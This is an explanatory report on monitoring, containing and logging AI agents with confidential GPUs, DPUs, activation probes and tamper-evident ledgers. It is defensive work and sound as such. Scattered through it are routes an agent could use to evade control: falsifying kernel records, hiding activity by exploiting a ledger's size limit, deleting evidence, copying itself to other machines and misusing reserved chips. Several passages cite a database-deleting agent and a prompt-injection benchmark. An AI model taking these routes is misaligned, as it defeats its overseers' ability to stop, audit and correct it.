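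- The GPU System Processor manages the chip's resources, takes commands from the driver and agrees encryption keys with it.
- The Secure Processor, or SEC2, appears to set up the protected part of the GPU's memory and produce the attestation report. It also checks incoming commands and wipes memory after use.

The attestation report has 64 entries, each with the hash of a component such as firmware. It can show that the GPU is genuine and started correctly, but it doesn't cover the customer's model or anything the model does.

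In ordinary mode, an administrator on the host can read the GPU's memory and many of its control registers. Confidential mode switches on a firewall that prevents this. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole 16 MB register area of an H100, four bytes at a time. About 8% of the reads returned a non-zero value in ordinary mode, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode. The remaining 1,042 readable fields may be harmless, but NVIDIA hasn't documented what all of them do.

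### What confidential mode protects, and what it costs

Confidential mode connects the GPU to a confidential virtual machine, which runs the software that controls the model. The two encrypt the data they exchange, so someone who controls the host can't read the prompts, the replies or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The data is unencrypted in the GPU's memory, but the firewall blocks the host from accessing it.

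This doesn't protect the model from its own virtual machine, which has full rights to configure the GPU. If the agent's programs ran in that machine and took over its kernel, the agent would control the GPU as well. Gu and colleagues also found that some information about the driver's commands passes through the host's memory unencrypted. An intruder on the host might be able to repeat, skip or reorder commands.

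Confidential mode also doesn't evaluate the model's output, so the GPU generates a command to delete the customer table the same way as one to copy it.

*GUARDAIN*, a research system by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, modifies the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A chip so that the chip doesn't have to trust the host. A model reaches the chip as a list of tasks, such as multiplying two matrices or copying a result to the host. A malicious host could add a task that copies out secret data, so the chip verifies the list before it starts. The added time was 0.91% for a small language model and 0.028% for one with 8 billion parameters. The check only detects tampering with the model's tasks, so a harmful reply from the genuine model would pass.

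*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) both measured the performance overhead of NVIDIA's confidential mode on Blackwell GPUs, the generation before Rubin. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala. Both companies are in the confidential computing business.

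| Work | GPU | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying large matrices | B300 | 0.2% |
| Running models, well-configured software | B200 | about 1–3% |
| Running models, standard software | B200 | 30–40% |
| Running models, several configurations | B300 | 13–27% |
| Training on eight GPUs | B200 | 10–13% |

In confidential mode, calculations run at almost full speed, and communication causes nearly all the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid found that sending the GPU one operation took 15.7 microseconds, up from 3.45 in normal mode. In a test with about 181 operations per step, sending them one by one made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the software recorded the sequence once and submitted it as a single unit, each step took only 4% longer. Yin and Wang closed 57% of the gap in one test by changing a scheduling setting. Configuration therefore probably explains much of the difference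 between the two papers, although Yin and Wang's B300 figures come from single runs.

Confidential mode also makes monitoring harder. Asad and Grunseid report that NVIDIA's profiling tools stop recording individual GPU operations, because the records could leak protected data. Copying data off the GPU becomes much slower. Yin and Wang measured 57 GB per second without confidential mode and 12 GB per second with it, which rose to 40 at best when several processes copied at once.

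### Guarantee processors

In *Part II* of a three-part report on Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a "guarantee processor" that would check an accelerator's work against agreed rules. They had governments and treaties in mind. For example, a company or country could use the processor to prove, without revealing its model, that it had kept to a limit on AI training. The processor and the accelerator would sit inside an enclosure that resists tampering or shows signs of it.

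#### Position

Petrie and Aarne consider several places for the processor, which differ in what they give access to and how hard they are to use.

| Position | Access | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| On the accelerator chip, or on a small chip beside it | The accelerator's internal state | Needs the chip maker's help and a new design |
| In the accelerator's memory chips | The model's weights and working data | Current memory chips have little or no processing ability |
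| On the network card | Traffic between servers, and possibly the accelerator's memory through DMA | Must keep up with very fast traffic |
| On the server's management module | Power use, and possibly the accelerator's memory | Lies off the main data path, so an attacker can fake its readings more easily |

They consider the network card the most promising place for outside developers, because a data centre can replace the card without changing the accelerator. If all data had to pass through the card, it could block work as well as observe it. Sentry has the same advantage because it is on the path to the model.

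#### Degrees of hardware change

Building the processor into new accelerators would give the best security and access. But Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development. There are three quicker options:

- **Retrofitted hardware.** A data centre could add a card to existing servers or replace one. An attacker might find it easier to disconnect than a built-in processor.
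- **New firmware.** The GPU System Processor reportedly has access to everything on the GPU, so it might be able to run the checks. In practice only the chip maker can provide this, because the chip rejects firmware without the maker's signature.
- **Software in a TEE on the host.** This is the fastest to deploy. It can produce evidence of what ran, but it can't stop the owner from running other software without the checks.

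#### Inputs and rules

The processor could use data from the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic, performance counters and power use. Combining several of these would make cheating harder, because an attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently.

In the most ambitious kind of check, the developer's software declares each operation, such as "multiply A by B and store the result in C", and the guarantee processor repeats a random part of the work to see whether the results match. It then checks whether the declared operations as a whole comply with the rules.

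Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be about as powerful as one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell GPU. It could then repeat roughly 0.5% of the work. If it picked whole operations at random, it would have a 39% chance of catching at least one false declaration if there were 100, and a 99% chance if there were 1,000. Those odds are good enough for a training run with billions of operations, but not for detecting one harmful step by an agent.

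For a simpler check, the processor could keep hashes of memory snapshots for a later audit, or estimate the type of work from power use and communication patterns. Alternatively, the accelerator could accept work only through a programming framework with the rules built in.

Petrie and Aarne work out one rule in detail, a limit on the total number of operations that go into a model. Each guarantee processor keeps a list of how many operations each accelerator has contributed and sends the list with any data that leaves. The receiving processor merges that list with its own. Keeping a separate count for each accelerator avoids counting the same work twice when data goes back and forth.

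Other rules could cover whether a workload includes reinforcement learning or how long a model reasons before it answers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists related uses for such hardware, including checking where chips are, how many are connected and whether their owner has a licence to use them.

These rules could help with an agent that misuses the accelerators themselves. For example, if an agent secretly started training a new model on chips reserved for running an approved one, the pattern of operations would change, and a guarantee processor should be able to detect the change. The rules would not help a company decide whether its migration agent should delete a table.

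#### What exists so far

The guarantee processor is still a design. The only prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power use. They wanted the full system ready by 2027, but estimated in April 2025 that deployment would take two to four years even if it was easy to fit into existing servers. NVIDIA's current version of confidential mode blocks other companies' devices from reading the GPU's memory directly, so a guarantee processor on a network card would need NVIDIA to change that.

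### The 3D Guard-Layer

Kurshan, Xie and Franzon (2025), in *3D Guard-Layer*, propose stacking a second layer of silicon on the AI chip. They designed it for chips in cars, drones and medical devices, which may have to respond to an attack without a network connection.

The extra layer would monitor the main chip in two ways. Sensors would measure heat, power and activity in each region of the chip. A sudden burst of activity in the region that handles images, for instance, could indicate an attack hidden in a picture. The layer would also run shadow models, which process the same kind of input as the main model, possibly from separate sensors. If the main model's behaviour looked wrong, a shadow model could take over.

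Kurshan and colleagues estimate only the area and cost. They put the extra manufacturing cost at 3.75% for expensive systems and close to 60% for the cheapest. In one possible arrangement, vertical connections must pass through the main chip. For the smallest chip they considered, 100,000 connections would take up 0.47% of its area, but this figure seems to include only the connections themselves. At the spacing they assume, the connections would be spread over almost 7% of the chip, though other circuits could use the gaps.

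They did not build the layer, simulate it or test whether it detects attacks. The layer would also be hard to transfer to a data centre. A shadow model can check a car's vision system because both should recognise the same stop sign. Two language models can carry out the same database migration in different but equally good ways, so a difference between them wouldn't show that either had done something wrong. A shadow model as capable as the main one would also need about as much hardware.

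### Signals on the chip

Most of the signals in these proposals reveal what kind of work the accelerator is doing, but little about its meaning.

| Signal | What it can reveal | Limitation for monitoring agents |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Which operations run, and whether they fit training or ordinary use | Harmless and harmful text need almost the same operations |
| Performance counters | The amount of calculation, memory use and communication | No information about content |
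| Power use | The rough type of work, in a way that is hard to fake | No information about content |
| Memory traffic | Weights, prompts and all intermediate results | Far too much data to copy |
| Activations | How the model represents the text it is processing | Needs a classifier to interpret them |

Activations are the most useful of these signals for judging an agent. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Activations depend on what the text means, so they differ between a request to repair a database and a request to break into one.

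### Classifiers that read activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. The simplest kind calculates

score = *w* · *x* + *b*

where *x* is the list of activations for a token, *w* contains one weight for each activation, and *b* is a constant. Developers choose *w* and *b* by training the probe on examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The probe raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. It costs very little to run because the model has already calculated the activations.

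#### Probes in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect users who want help with cyberattacks. Google now uses such probes in Gemini. The researchers compared several probe designs on Gemini 2.5 Flash and also asked the same model to classify the requests from their text.

| Error | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
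|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Missed attacks, several-turn conversations | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Missed attacks, disguised by another model | 48% | 42% | 21% |
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short attack among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens barely changes the result. The selected probe calculates a weighted average for each run of ten tokens and uses the highest. The difference matters for agents that work overnight, because they build up very long prompts.

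The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. When the probe handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than for either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

*Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) also describes preliminary tests in which probes outperformed language models that read the text, including GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini. Those models are much weaker than the ones a company could use as monitors at the end of 2026.

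#### A probe that ranked well and caught nothing

The Gemini probes check requests from users, but an agent can also go wrong during a legitimate task, for example after reading a web page with hidden instructions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe in that situation with AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides such instructions in tool results. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B and attempted each case ten times. The probe read the model's activations just after the agent received the hidden instructions and predicted whether the agent would carry them out.

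The probe scored a randomly chosen unsafe attempt higher than a randomly chosen safe one 92% of the time, which is a good result by a common measure. But a working monitor needs a fixed threshold, and Gao set one in advance that was meant to cause false alarms in no more than 5% of cases. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. In the same test, a different activation probe caused false alarms in 18.7% of cases with a threshold meant to allow 10%.

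The first probe could rank most pairs of safe and unsafe attempts correctly and still catch nothing, because the threshold depends on the few safe attempts with the highest scores. If those score higher than every unsafe attempt, a threshold strict enough to avoid false alarms will also miss all the unsafe ones. Gao cautions that the test included fewer unsafe cases than the planned minimum of 40. Monitors that combined activations with other information did better on two simpler tasks. With a 5% threshold, they caught 64% of high-stakes requests and predicted 72% of refusals.

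Long runs make false alarms a bigger problem. A probe with a 5% false alarm rate per check has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent checks. To keep that chance at 5% over a night of 5,000 model calls, the rate per call would have to be about one in 100,000.

It is more practical to set the threshold using whole jobs. Gao gives the minimum number of safe examples needed as

*m* ≥ log *δ* / log(1 − *α*)

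where *α* is the acceptable false alarm rate and *δ* is the chance of choosing a threshold that exceeds it. If both are 5%, *m* is 59. The company would record 59 independent, safe overnight jobs and set the threshold at the highest score in any of them. This limits false alarms only if future jobs resemble the recorded ones, and it doesn't guarantee that the probe will catch anything.

#### Running a probe where the agent can't reach it

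These papers measure how accurate probes are and how much compute they use, but not how well they resist tampering. It is unclear whether anyone has run a probe in its own security domain. A probe normally runs as part of the software that operates the model. If the agent's programs are on another machine, as in NVIDIA's design, the agent would have to break into the model's server to switch the probe off.

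A company could add protection by running that software, including the probe, in a confidential virtual machine with the GPU in confidential mode. The host then couldn't alter the probe, and attestation could cover its code. But the agent could still send a prompt that exploits a bug in the software.

Recalculating the activations on a separate accelerator, with no connection to the agent, would give stronger isolation. Gao points out that activations depend only on the model's weights and inputs. If a DPU recorded the prompts and replies, the separate accelerator could use them with a copy of the model to recalculate the activations and run the probe. Doing this for every message would take a lot of extra computing power. The alarm would also come after the model had replied, unless the DPU held the reply back.

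### How much data can leave the chip

A monitor on a DPU could also receive the activations directly, if the link is fast enough. As an illustration, suppose that 1,000 agents each generate 100 tokens per second, and that each token has 20 kB of activations per layer (10,000 numbers of two bytes each). One layer then produces

1,000 × 100 × 20 kB = 2 GB per second

and a model with 100 layers produces 200 GB per second. Petrie and Aarne give a speed of 800 gigabits per second, or 100 GB per second, for NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 network card. A DPU link of that speed could carry one layer with 2% of its capacity, but all 100 layers would need twice its capacity.

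The real amount could be much higher, because the model also computes activations for the text it reads. If it reads ten new tokens for each one it writes, a single layer produces 22 GB per second, and the link can carry the activations from only four layers.

Confidential mode lowers the limit further. If eight GPUs shared the original load equally, each would have to export 25 GB per second for all 100 layers, about twice the 12 GB per second that Yin and Wang measured for a single process. Several processes might reach that rate, but they would compete with the model's own transfers.

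The next table shows what a monitor could collect in the original example, assuming four bytes per text token and per probe score. The last row uses Petrie and Aarne's figure for one H100.

| Data | Amount per second | Can a 100 GB/s link carry all of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the replies | 0.4 MB | Yes |
| One probe score per token for each of 100 layers | 40 MB | Yes |
| Activations from one layer | 2 GB | Yes |
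| Activations from 100 layers | 200 GB | No, half at most |
| Memory traffic of one H100 | about 3,000 GB | No, about 3% at most |

It therefore makes sense to run the probes on the accelerator and send every score to the DPU with the full text. The monitor can then request the activations from all 100 layers only for agents with suspicious scores. One agent's activations come to 200 MB per second, so even if the probes flagged 80 of the 1,000 agents at once, the link would carry only 16 GB per second.

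For the other agents, the monitor can save a random sample of replies to look for behaviour that the probes miss. If an agent misbehaves in hundreds of replies, a 1% sample would probably include at least one of them, but it would have only a 1% chance of including the one reply in which an agent decides to delete a table.

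## Stopping an agent and keeping a reliable record

A monitor that checks requests inline can refuse a harmful one. If it checks them out of band, it can only cut the agent off before it does something else. A mistaken refusal is also less disruptive than a mistaken cut-off, because the agent can usually continue with the rest of its task after a refusal, whereas a cut-off ends the run.

Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes an NVIDIA test of OpenShell in which agents tried to get write access to a protected GitHub repository, in ten sessions of 30 minutes and two of two hours. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. The reviewer's mistake did no harm because there was another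 check between the approval and the action, although the test lasted only nine hours and NVIDIA was testing its own product.

A monitor can block only actions that a rule covers or a classifier recognises, so the company also needs a way to stop an agent that gets past these checks.

### Ways to cut an agent off

Closing the agent's connections is usually the quickest way to stop it, because the DPU can do it without the host's help. NVIDIA says developers can use DOCA Flow, a software library, to turn the card into a firewall that tracks connections and blocks unauthorised ones, even when the traffic is encrypted. Once cut off from its model, the migration agent can't plan another step, but its scripts keep running on the host. Work on the GPUs may continue too. NVLink traffic doesn't cross a DPU, as WWT notes, so the card couldn't interrupt a training job that an agent had spread across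 the GPUs of one rack.

Withdrawing the agent's credentials also affects machines that have no monitored card. In Airlock, the supervisor holds the real keys and could stop adding them to requests. Without such a supervisor, the company has to revoke the credentials at each service. NVIDIA says revoking them through ServiceNow takes seconds, compared with the milliseconds it claims for Sentry. Biometric Update also mentions short-lived credentials from HashiCorp Vault, which expire even if nobody revokes them. But many databases check a password only at login, so the company must also close any open sessions.

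File access is the job of DOCA Vault, which has no connection with HashiCorp's product. NVIDIA describes how it works:

1. A companion program, DOCA SNAP, makes network storage look like a local drive. The host uses its normal storage drivers, and its requests go to the card.
2. Vault intercepts each request and uses information from Argus to identify the process behind it, the file and the action, such as open, read or write.
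3. Vault compares these with its rules and allows or blocks the request before the host gets any data.

A rule could let the migration script read the file of old addresses and stop every other program from opening it. Vault can also restrict which programs may run and prevent the creation of new files. These rules refuse particular requests, but an operator could presumably use the same mechanism to quarantine an agent by blocking all its requests at once.

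Vault's weak point is its dependence on Argus. An agent that controls the kernel could falsify the records that Argus reads to make its own process look like the migration script. Vault also can't take back what the host has already read. If a copy of the address file is still in the host's memory, the agent can keep using it.

The last option is to suspend or end the agent's process. Suspending it is better for an investigation because this preserves the process's memory, including any scripts the agent never saved to disk. But the operating system or the hypervisor normally suspends a process, and the agent may control both. Hardwareluxx reports that Sentry can block access or interrupt an agent's communication, which would isolate the agent but not end its process. An operator can always switch the server off through its management controller, but this also stops every other agent on the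 server and erases the contents of memory.

In Airlock, the agent's virtual machine gets its whole file system from the supervisor. If the supervisor stopped answering file requests, the agent could use only what was already in memory.

If operators revoke an agent's credentials first, the agent may notice and use its remaining access to delete evidence. It is probably safest to cut off the network and block file changes at the same time, then suspend the process and copy its memory while revoking the credentials.

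### Half-finished work and copies on other machines

Suppose the migration agent copies ten million customer records in batches of 10,000, and the monitor cuts it off during batch 613. Most databases treat each batch as a transaction, meaning they save all of it or none of it. When the connection closes, the new database discards the incomplete batch and keeps the first 612.

This is easy to repair if the old database is still complete. It is harder if the agent was deleting each batch from the old database as it went, because a transaction in one database doesn't cover the other. Stopping the agent between the two steps leaves a duplicate batch if it copies first, and loses 10,000 records if it deletes first. The company should therefore have the agent number each batch, so that repeating one does no harm, and delete nothing until someone has checked the new database. Payments and emails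 need more caution because nobody can reliably undo them.

Cutting off one agent may also leave others running. NVIDIA notes that agents can start other agents to work with them. An agent can also copy itself easily, because apart from the model it consists mostly of a small program and a text history of its work, which may be only a few hundred kilobytes. It could save both on another server and set a timer to start the copy later.

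To find these copies, the company needs a list of every machine the agent logged in to and every job it started, taken from the monitor's records rather than the agent's. If every job carries the original agent's identity, the company can revoke access for all of them at once. Closing the company's model account stops any copies that use it, but a copy running a downloaded model on an unmonitored machine would keep running.

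### What "within milliseconds" could mean

NVIDIA says that Sentry can stop an agent within milliseconds, but reports of the claim suggest different starting points for that time. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia says new tool can contain rogue AI agents in "milliseconds"*, quotes a promise to "quarantine agents that attempt to move outside their boundaries in milliseconds". IT-Online's *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents* (2026) has similar wording, which suggests that the time is measured from the agent's attempt. In Hardwareluxx's account, Sentry first detects a violation and can then enforce a response within milliseconds, so the figure would exclude detection time.

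The full delay is

total delay = time to notice + time to decide + time to act

The table shows how much this matters if acting takes 5 milliseconds, a written rule takes 1 millisecond, and a classifier takes half a second, as some older ones do.

| How the monitor finds the problem | Notice | Decide | Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule applied to a network request | about 0 | 1 ms | 5 ms | 6 ms |
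| Classifier working on a copy of the request | about 0 | 500 ms | 5 ms | 505 ms |
| Memory reading once per second | 500 ms on average | 1 ms | 5 ms | 506 ms on average |

The claim is plausible for the first row. For the other two, it could be true only of the last step.

It is also unclear what Sentry stops. Some accounts describe it as quarantining an agent and others a "workload", and quarantining could mean blocking traffic, pausing a container or both. No test of the claim appears to be public, and the GitHub experiment tested OpenShell. A convincing test would trigger thousands of known violations on a busy server and record when the last byte left, when the last file changed and when the process stopped. It should include the slowest results as well as the average.

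*Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (Uko, 2026) mentions a coding agent that deleted a company's entire database in nine seconds. Cutting an agent off within milliseconds could save most of the data if the deletion takes many commands, but will come too late if it takes only one.

Even 5 milliseconds is a long time on a fast network. NVIDIA says that its cards can enforce network and file rules at up to 800 gigabits per second, which is 100 gigabytes per second. At that speed, the amount that can pass before the cut-off is

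100 GB/s × 0.005 s = 0.5 GB = 500 MB

or 500,000 customer records of one kilobyte each. This is an upper limit, because one agent will rarely have the whole link to itself. Over a 10-gigabit internet connection, the figure is about 6 MB, or 6,000 records.

A faster cut-off reduces large leaks like these, but the most damaging messages can be tiny. A password or a command to delete a table fits in a single network packet, which would leave long before the 5 milliseconds had passed. The only way to stop such a message is to check it before it leaves.

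### A log that reveals tampering

After a cut-off, the company needs to know what the agent did, but an agent that took over the host could have edited any log there. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable, though it doesn't prevent them.

The usual method is to chain the records together with hashes, using the same rule as the register that measures software at start-up. In this example, an intruder deletes the record of the agent opening the payroll folder. The toy hash is again the remainder after dividing by 97.

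| Record | Hash of the record | Chain in the original log | Chain after the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the old database | 12 | 0012 → 12 | 0012 → 12 |
| Opened the payroll folder | 30 | 1230 → 66 | (deleted) |
| Closed the old database | 25 | 6625 → 29 | 1225 → 61 |

The chain now ends in 61 instead of 29. But the intruder can replace all the stored values with the new ones, and the shorter log will look consistent. The deletion is detectable only if someone else knows that the chain should end in 29.

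Signatures help against an intruder who doesn't have the logging program's private key, but an intruder who takes over the program can use the key to sign the false chain. The program should therefore regularly send its latest value to an append-only store, a service on another machine that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. Once the store has received the value 29, the intruder can't change or remove it.

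According to NVIDIA, Sentry keeps tamper-evident records on the BlueField-4 card. These records should survive an attack on the host, but someone who took over the card might be able to delete them. NVIDIA also says Argus can send its findings to outside security systems, and a company should use this option for anything it may need as evidence.

### How Airlock's ledger works

Airlock includes a logging program called the agent ledger. It runs beside the supervisor, and Abdollahi and colleagues describe four kinds of record:

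- each policy that the supervisor's machine loads, with its hash;
- decisions about file requests, including refusals;
- each connection that the agent opens, with its destination;
- each connection and each DNS query (a request to look up a website's address) that leaves the supervisor's machine.

The last two overlap so that an investigator can compare what the agent asked for with what actually went out. To save space, the ledger combines the reads and writes of an open file into one record, but records every creation, renaming and deletion separately.

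The ledger chains the records and, by default, groups them into two-second windows. For each window, it sends one entry to Azure Confidential Ledger, an append-only store run by Microsoft. The entry contains the latest chain value, a hash covering the whole window and as many of the records as fit into 8 KB. Microsoft's service returns a signed receipt. If nothing happens, the ledger still writes a record every ten seconds, so a reviewer can tell an idle agent from a ledger that has stopped working.

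Unlike file requests, new HTTPS connections, the encrypted kind that most web services use, have to wait until the outside store has confirmed the record of them. The supervisor's machine doesn't open one before then because nobody can undo a connection once it has left the machine.

In the tests, each new HTTPS connection waited 259 milliseconds on average. A typical task opened 14.6 of them, mostly to reach the model, which adds up to

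14.6 × 0.259 s ≈ 3.8 s

per task. File records added only 0.07 seconds. Overall, the average task took 95.0 seconds with the ledger and 91.4 without it, an increase of 4%.

A job that makes 5,000 calls to the model would wait about 22 minutes in total if every call opened a new connection. Sending several calls over one connection would shorten the wait but make the ledger less detailed, because the ledger records only when each connection opens and closes and where it goes. It doesn't record what the agent sends, so it wouldn't reveal the invented dates of birth.

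### Which records survive an attack on the supervisor

If the agent uses a bug in the supervisor to take over the supervisor's machine, it also gets the ledger's private key. It can then delete the local log and sign new entries, but it can't change entries already in the outside store.

| Record | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| New HTTPS connections from before the takeover | The outside store has evidence of every one |
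| Other records in confirmed windows | They survive if they fitted into the entry; otherwise only their number and a hash remain |
| File requests, DNS queries and unencrypted web requests from the last few seconds | The agent can delete or change them |
| Anything recorded after the takeover | Nobody can rely on it |

An agent that plans ahead could exploit the 8 KB limit. It could create hundreds of files, open a sensitive file within the same two seconds, and delete the local log after taking over the supervisor. The outside store would show that records were missing, but possibly not which file the agent had opened. A larger limit, or a second store for the overflow, would fix this.

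It is also hard to work out when the takeover happened. The agent can keep writing normal-looking entries with the correct key, so the ledger may show no break. Investigators would need other evidence, such as traffic records from a network card, to decide how much of the ledger to believe.

### Restoring an old state

Hashes and signatures can show that nobody has altered a file, but not that it is the latest version. Suppose the policy let the migration agent read the personnel folder on Monday, and the company signed a stricter policy on Tuesday. On Wednesday, an intruder who controls the disk carries out a rollback attack by putting Monday's copy back and restarting the supervisor. The signature is still valid because the company did sign that policy. A nonce shows only that an attestation report is new, not that the files on the disk are, so it doesn't prevent this attack.

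Restoring an old copy of an agent's saved state is especially risky when the agent runs for days, because that state includes what the agent has already done. Omega's policies, for example, can limit an agent to one purchase. If the saved state contains the count, restoring a copy from before the purchase resets the count to zero, and the agent can buy again. Even a well-behaved agent might repeat Saturday's payments if someone restored it to Friday's state.

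One defence is a security chip counter that can only go up. The supervisor includes a number in each signed state, and the chip stores the latest number. If the counter is at 42 and the disk contains state 41, the supervisor does not start. To survive a power failure, the supervisor should save state 43 alongside state 42, then raise the counter, and only then delete state 42. That way, one of the saved states always matches the counter.

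Secure boot uses rollback counters in a similar way for firmware. But firmware changes a few times a year, while an agent's state may change every few seconds, and some chips may not be able to update a counter that often. The counter also doesn't move with the agent to another server.

An outside registry avoids both problems. ShieldFS, the disk protection that Abdollahi and colleagues tried adding to Airlock, uses one. Whenever ShieldFS commits changes to the disk, it calculates a value from the disk's new contents and waits for the registry to acknowledge it. If someone later restores an old copy of the disk, the copy's value won't match the latest one in the registry. In this experiment, Azure Confidential Ledger served as both the registry and the log store.

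Without ShieldFS, the agent ledger provides weaker protection. It records the hash of each policy, so if the supervisor loaded Monday's policy on Wednesday, the hash would appear in Wednesday's log, but the supervisor would already be applying the old policy by the time anyone noticed.

An intruder could also start two copies of an agent from the same valid state on different servers. A witness can detect this if it accepts only one successor to each state. If both copies start from state 42, the witness accepts state 43 from the first copy to register it and rejects the other copy's version.

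Sometimes the company itself will want to restore an agent to an earlier state, such as the one before a migration went wrong. It can save the contents of state 41 as a new state 44 and record the reason in the log. The restored agent will then need a list of everything that happened after state 41, because restoring it does not undo database changes, emails or payments.

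## Deciding whether an agent's behaviour is acceptable

Before a monitor can stop an agent, a program has to decide that the agent's behaviour is unacceptable. Isolation protects this program, but it will make the same mistakes on its own chip as it would on the host. Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* notes that NVIDIA's platform won't prevent AI models from being deceitful or making mistakes, and that the organisations that deploy agents must write the rules themselves.

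### A support ticket that breaks no rule

NVIDIA warns that an agent can complete its assignment "and still cross a security boundary". An agent can also do harm without crossing any boundary.

Suppose the import into the new database fails at two in the morning with an obscure error. The policy lets the migration agent open support tickets with the database's maker, because the company's engineers often do so. The agent opens a ticket, describes the error and attaches 200 customer records that trigger it, including names, addresses and dates of birth.

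The agent has sent the private data of 200 people to another company, yet every check passes. The agent has permission to read customer records because it has to copy them. The support site is an approved destination, the password is valid, and a 200 KB upload isn't unusual. NVIDIA says an agent can't move data out of OpenShell's sandbox "unless the policy explicitly allows it", and this policy does. Nobody has hijacked the agent, which was trying to fix the error.

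*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) notes that harm can come from a combination of authorised actions rather than from any one of them. Here the agent may read records and open tickets, but it shouldn't put the records in a ticket. Listing every bad combination in advance is impractical, because 50 permitted kinds of action allow 2,500 sequences of two and 125,000 of three.

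A rule can take some of this history into account. For example, the company could let an agent that has read customer records send data only to the new database and its own model. This would block the ticket. But the migration agent reads customer records in its first minute, so it could never ask for support. The company could instead use one agent that handles the records and has no outside contacts, and another that writes the tickets and never receives a record. Messages between the two agents would then need their own check.

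### Fixed rules and learned classifiers

A classifier might do better than a rule in cases like the support ticket. A classifier trained to recognise personal data could find the names and dates of birth in the attachment, even if nobody had thought about support tickets.

A classifier could miss sensitive data, for instance if the agent compressed the file before uploading it, or block a harmless ticket that contained invented sample data. Its decisions are also harder to predict than those of a written rule, and an agent could try different wordings to get past it. Classifiers that read the model's activations also raise false alarms.

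A monitoring system can use a language model's judgement and still enforce fixed rules. Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026) describes an open-source program that does this, written by the security engineer Niels Provos. The user writes instructions for the agent in plain English. A language model translates them into rules before the agent starts, and other automated steps generate test cases and compare the rules with the user's intent. While the agent works, a separate process checks each tool call against the finished rules and allows it, blocks it or asks a person. If parts of a call get different results, the strictest applies.

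This lets someone inspect the language model's mistakes before they have consequences. But the rules still cover only the cases that the user and the model identified. Provos calls the program an early research effort.

NVIDIA's platform allows for both fixed rules and classifiers. According to ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*, NVIDIA says Sentry's record of what agents do helps other safety systems decide when to intervene. In December, NVIDIA described security products with their own models for classifying agents' behaviour. In such a setup, Sentry supplies some of the evidence and another company's classifier judges it. Fixed rules make sense for actions that are never acceptable, such as deleting backups, and classifiers make sense for content that is hard to describe in a rule.

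### AEGIS: rules based on the agent's task

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, tested how far task-specific rules can go. Their system, AEGIS, uses software to monitor agents on scientific computing clusters. Its probes run in the kernel of the agent's own machine, so an agent that took over the kernel could send AEGIS false evidence. The researchers assume that the kernel is trustworthy.

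AEGIS is meant for hijacked agents, which have valid logins but follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in their data. It works as follows:

1. Each agent gets a profile of what its task requires. The profile can limit the agent's folders, network destinations and tools, the amount of data it sends, and its exchanges with other agents. A person can write the profile or start from a template, or a language model can derive it from a description of the task.
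2. The probes record which files the agent opens, which programs it starts, where it connects and how much data it transfers. Once a second, the machine signs this evidence and sends it to a central verifier.
3. The verifier compares the evidence with the profile. It also compares agents with each other, and raises an alert if one agent writes to a file and another reads the file soon afterwards.
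4. The response depends on how serious the violation is. AEGIS can slow the agent down, withdraw its access to files, suspend it, or end its job and revoke its credentials.

Li and colleagues tried four attacks on a working installation, three times each. AEGIS detected all of them every time.

| Attack | How it works | Data sent before detection (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned file | Hidden instructions in shared scientific data | 68 bytes |
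| Shared machine | Hidden instructions in a temporary folder that several users' jobs can access | 50 bytes |
| Compromised tool | A tool returns hidden instructions with its results | 519 bytes |
| Cooperating agents | One agent leaves data in a shared folder, and another sends it out | 503 bytes |

The median delay was about 500 milliseconds for each attack. This is half the reporting interval, because the researchers started the attacks halfway through an interval. Reporting every 100 milliseconds cut the delay to 50 milliseconds but raised the verifier's processor use from about 0.04% to 0.44%.

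AEGIS detects violations after they happen and doesn't block the first one. In a simulation where every attack successfully sent its data out, the amounts were 68, 50, 519 and 521 bytes. These closely match the amounts in the live tests, which suggests that nearly all the data had gone before the alarm there too. A password or an access key fits into 50 bytes.

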